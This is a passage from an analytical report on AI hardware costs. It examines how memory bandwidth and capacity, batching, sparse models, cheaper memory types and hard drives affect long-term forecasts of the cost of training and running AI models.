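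That is probably too favourable, because buyers pay for capacity as well as bandwidth, and an AI model has to fit in memory however slowly the chip reads it. The 80-fold figure is also for peak speed. Extra arithmetic capacity helps only if a program can reuse the data already on the chip. Otherwise the processor waits for more data. So the gap partly reflects programs written to reuse data and partly unused arithmetic capacity.

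The adaptation helps explain why the performance per dollar of AI chips kept growing by 31–49% a year in the series that Del Sozzo and colleagues and Epoch AI compiled, even though these chips include expensive memory. How long this growth can continue depends on how much further each method can be taken.

Storing weights at lower precision reduces the memory a model needs. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 70 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits. But halving the bits usually doubles the speed of the arithmetic as well as halving the data to read, so it doesn't close the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. There is also little room to reduce precision below 4 bits.

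Batching users together lets a chip read each weight once for all of them, but the chip still has to read each user's key-value cache separately. To illustrate with invented numbers, the weights might take up 70 gigabytes, and each user's cache might take up 0.5 gigabytes for a short conversation or 5 for a long one.

| Users served together | Gigabytes read per token, short conversations | Gigabytes read per token, long conversations |
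|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.5 | 75 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 12 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 5.7 |
| 250 | 0.8 | 5.3 |

Serving 250 users together cuts the data per token about 90-fold for short conversations but only 14-fold for long ones. Most of the gain for long conversations comes from the first few dozen users, because the caches soon become larger than the weights. With 250 long conversations, the weights and caches need 1,320 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of almost five Nvidia B300 chips.

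A mixture-of-experts model, a type of sparse model, divides many of its weights into groups called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a language model from China, has 256 experts. This design saves much computation, but memory still has to hold every expert because the next token may need a different one. Sparse models therefore lower the total cost but need more memory per operation. Ma and Patterson write that sparse models help with training but are harder to run once trained.

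Batching also helps less with sparse models. If each token uses 8 of 256 experts, each expert processes only about 8 tokens from a batch of 250. The operator would need about 8,000 users at once to use each expert's weights 250 times.

Much of the data in memory rarely changes. A model's weights, for example, stay the same once training ends, so they could be stored in a cheaper kind of memory that is slow to write but fast to read. The flash maker SanDisk has proposed high-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash dies the way HBM stacks DRAM dies. Ma and Patterson estimate that one stack would hold 512 gigabytes, compared with 48 for an HBM4 stack, and could be read at the same speed, 1,638 gigabytes per second.

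High-bandwidth flash could not completely replace HBM because it takes microseconds to respond, reads thousands of bytes at a time, and wears out if programs write to it too often. Ma and Patterson consider it suitable for weights and for large reference collections, such as stored web pages, but not for key-value caches that change with every token.

Ordinary servers can also move rarely used data to older DRAM from a previous generation of machines, or to new kinds of memory that are slower to write. Intel sold one of these, Optane, but has discontinued it. *The Kernel's Write* reports that Optane took 305–374 nanoseconds for a random read, compared with 80–120 for DRAM, partly because its controller did extra work to make it behave like DRAM. The paper proposes having the operating system do that work instead. It projects speeds ranging from 10% faster than DRAM to 220% slower, based on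 a prototype that uses a different type of memory.

Switching to a cheaper kind of memory lowers the cost once. If half the data moved to memory that costs a fifth as much per gigabyte, the total memory bill would fall by 40%, about as much as in five years of 10% annual declines. After that, the bill would fall faster than before only if the new memory fell in price faster than DRAM.

Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid DRAM by building AI chips that relied entirely on SRAM. Language models soon outgrew the SRAM on those chips, and, according to Ma and Patterson, both companies had to add external DRAM.

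Several trends in AI also increase the need for memory. Users give models longer documents, which enlarge the key-value cache, and so do the long chains of intermediate text that reasoning models write before they answer. Adding database search results to the prompt has the same effect, as does handling images, audio and video. The only recent development Ma and Patterson name that mainly needs more computation is diffusion, in which a model produces a whole output at once and then refines it in steps.

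Memory per operation will probably keep falling in tasks where programs can reuse data, but not at a steady 14% a year. Numerical precision can't go much lower, batching has diminishing returns, and longer contexts offset the savings from both. For a ten-year forecast, a range from the fixed-ratio result of 5 times cheaper to the more favourable 20 times reflects the uncertainty better than either figure alone.

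### Training and text generation

Memory's slow progress matters more for running AI models than for training them. Ma and Patterson note that training resembles processing a user's prompt, which is often limited by computation, rather than decoding, which is limited by memory.

Training is also less urgent than answering users. A training run takes weeks, so its operator can arrange the work to keep the processors busy. Users expect an answer within seconds, which limits how long an operator can hold requests to collect a large batch.

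This makes the single price in Cotra's model less of a problem, because she forecasts the cost of a training run. A forecast of how many copies of an AI model a company could afford to run, or how much text those copies could produce, needs a separate rate for memory. So does a forecast in which models use far more computation to reason before they answer.

Memory prices also affect the cost of training. Ma and Patterson write that no GPU or TPU (Google's AI chip) had yet been designed solely for running language models, and that companies use the same families of chips to train and run them. Anyone who buys a chip for training therefore pays for its HBM too. If makers began to sell separate chips for the two jobs, training chips could carry less memory, and the cost of training would follow the price of logic more closely.

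### Why hard drives hardly affect the total

Hard drive prices also fell by only about 10% a year from 2011 to mid-2025, but disks make up too little of an AI system's cost for this to matter much. There is no established figure for their share, so we have to estimate it with an example. Suppose a company buys one 30-terabyte hard drive for every Nvidia H100. The H100 cost about $26,000 in late 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the drive cost $495 in the third quarter of that year, or 1.9% of the combined price. At the drive's August 2026 price of $1,216, its share rises to 4.5%. Both shares would be smaller if the rest of the server were included.

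One drive per chip is also a generous assumption. A cluster of 10,000 chips would have 300,000 terabytes of storage. A training set of 20 trillion tokens, at about 4 bytes of text per token, takes up 80 terabytes, or three drives. A company that trains on text would have trouble filling the rest, even with several copies of the data and hundreds of saved versions of the model.

Disks remain a small part of the total when they are added to the cost model. If they start at 2% of the cost, with logic and memory at 49% each, and get 10% cheaper a year, they make up 3.6% after ten years. Their share grows because logic becomes so cheap, but it can't overtake memory's while disk and memory prices fall at the same rate. A company that trains on large amounts of video, or keeps most of its data for many years, could spend considerably more on disks and should include them as a third term in the forecast.
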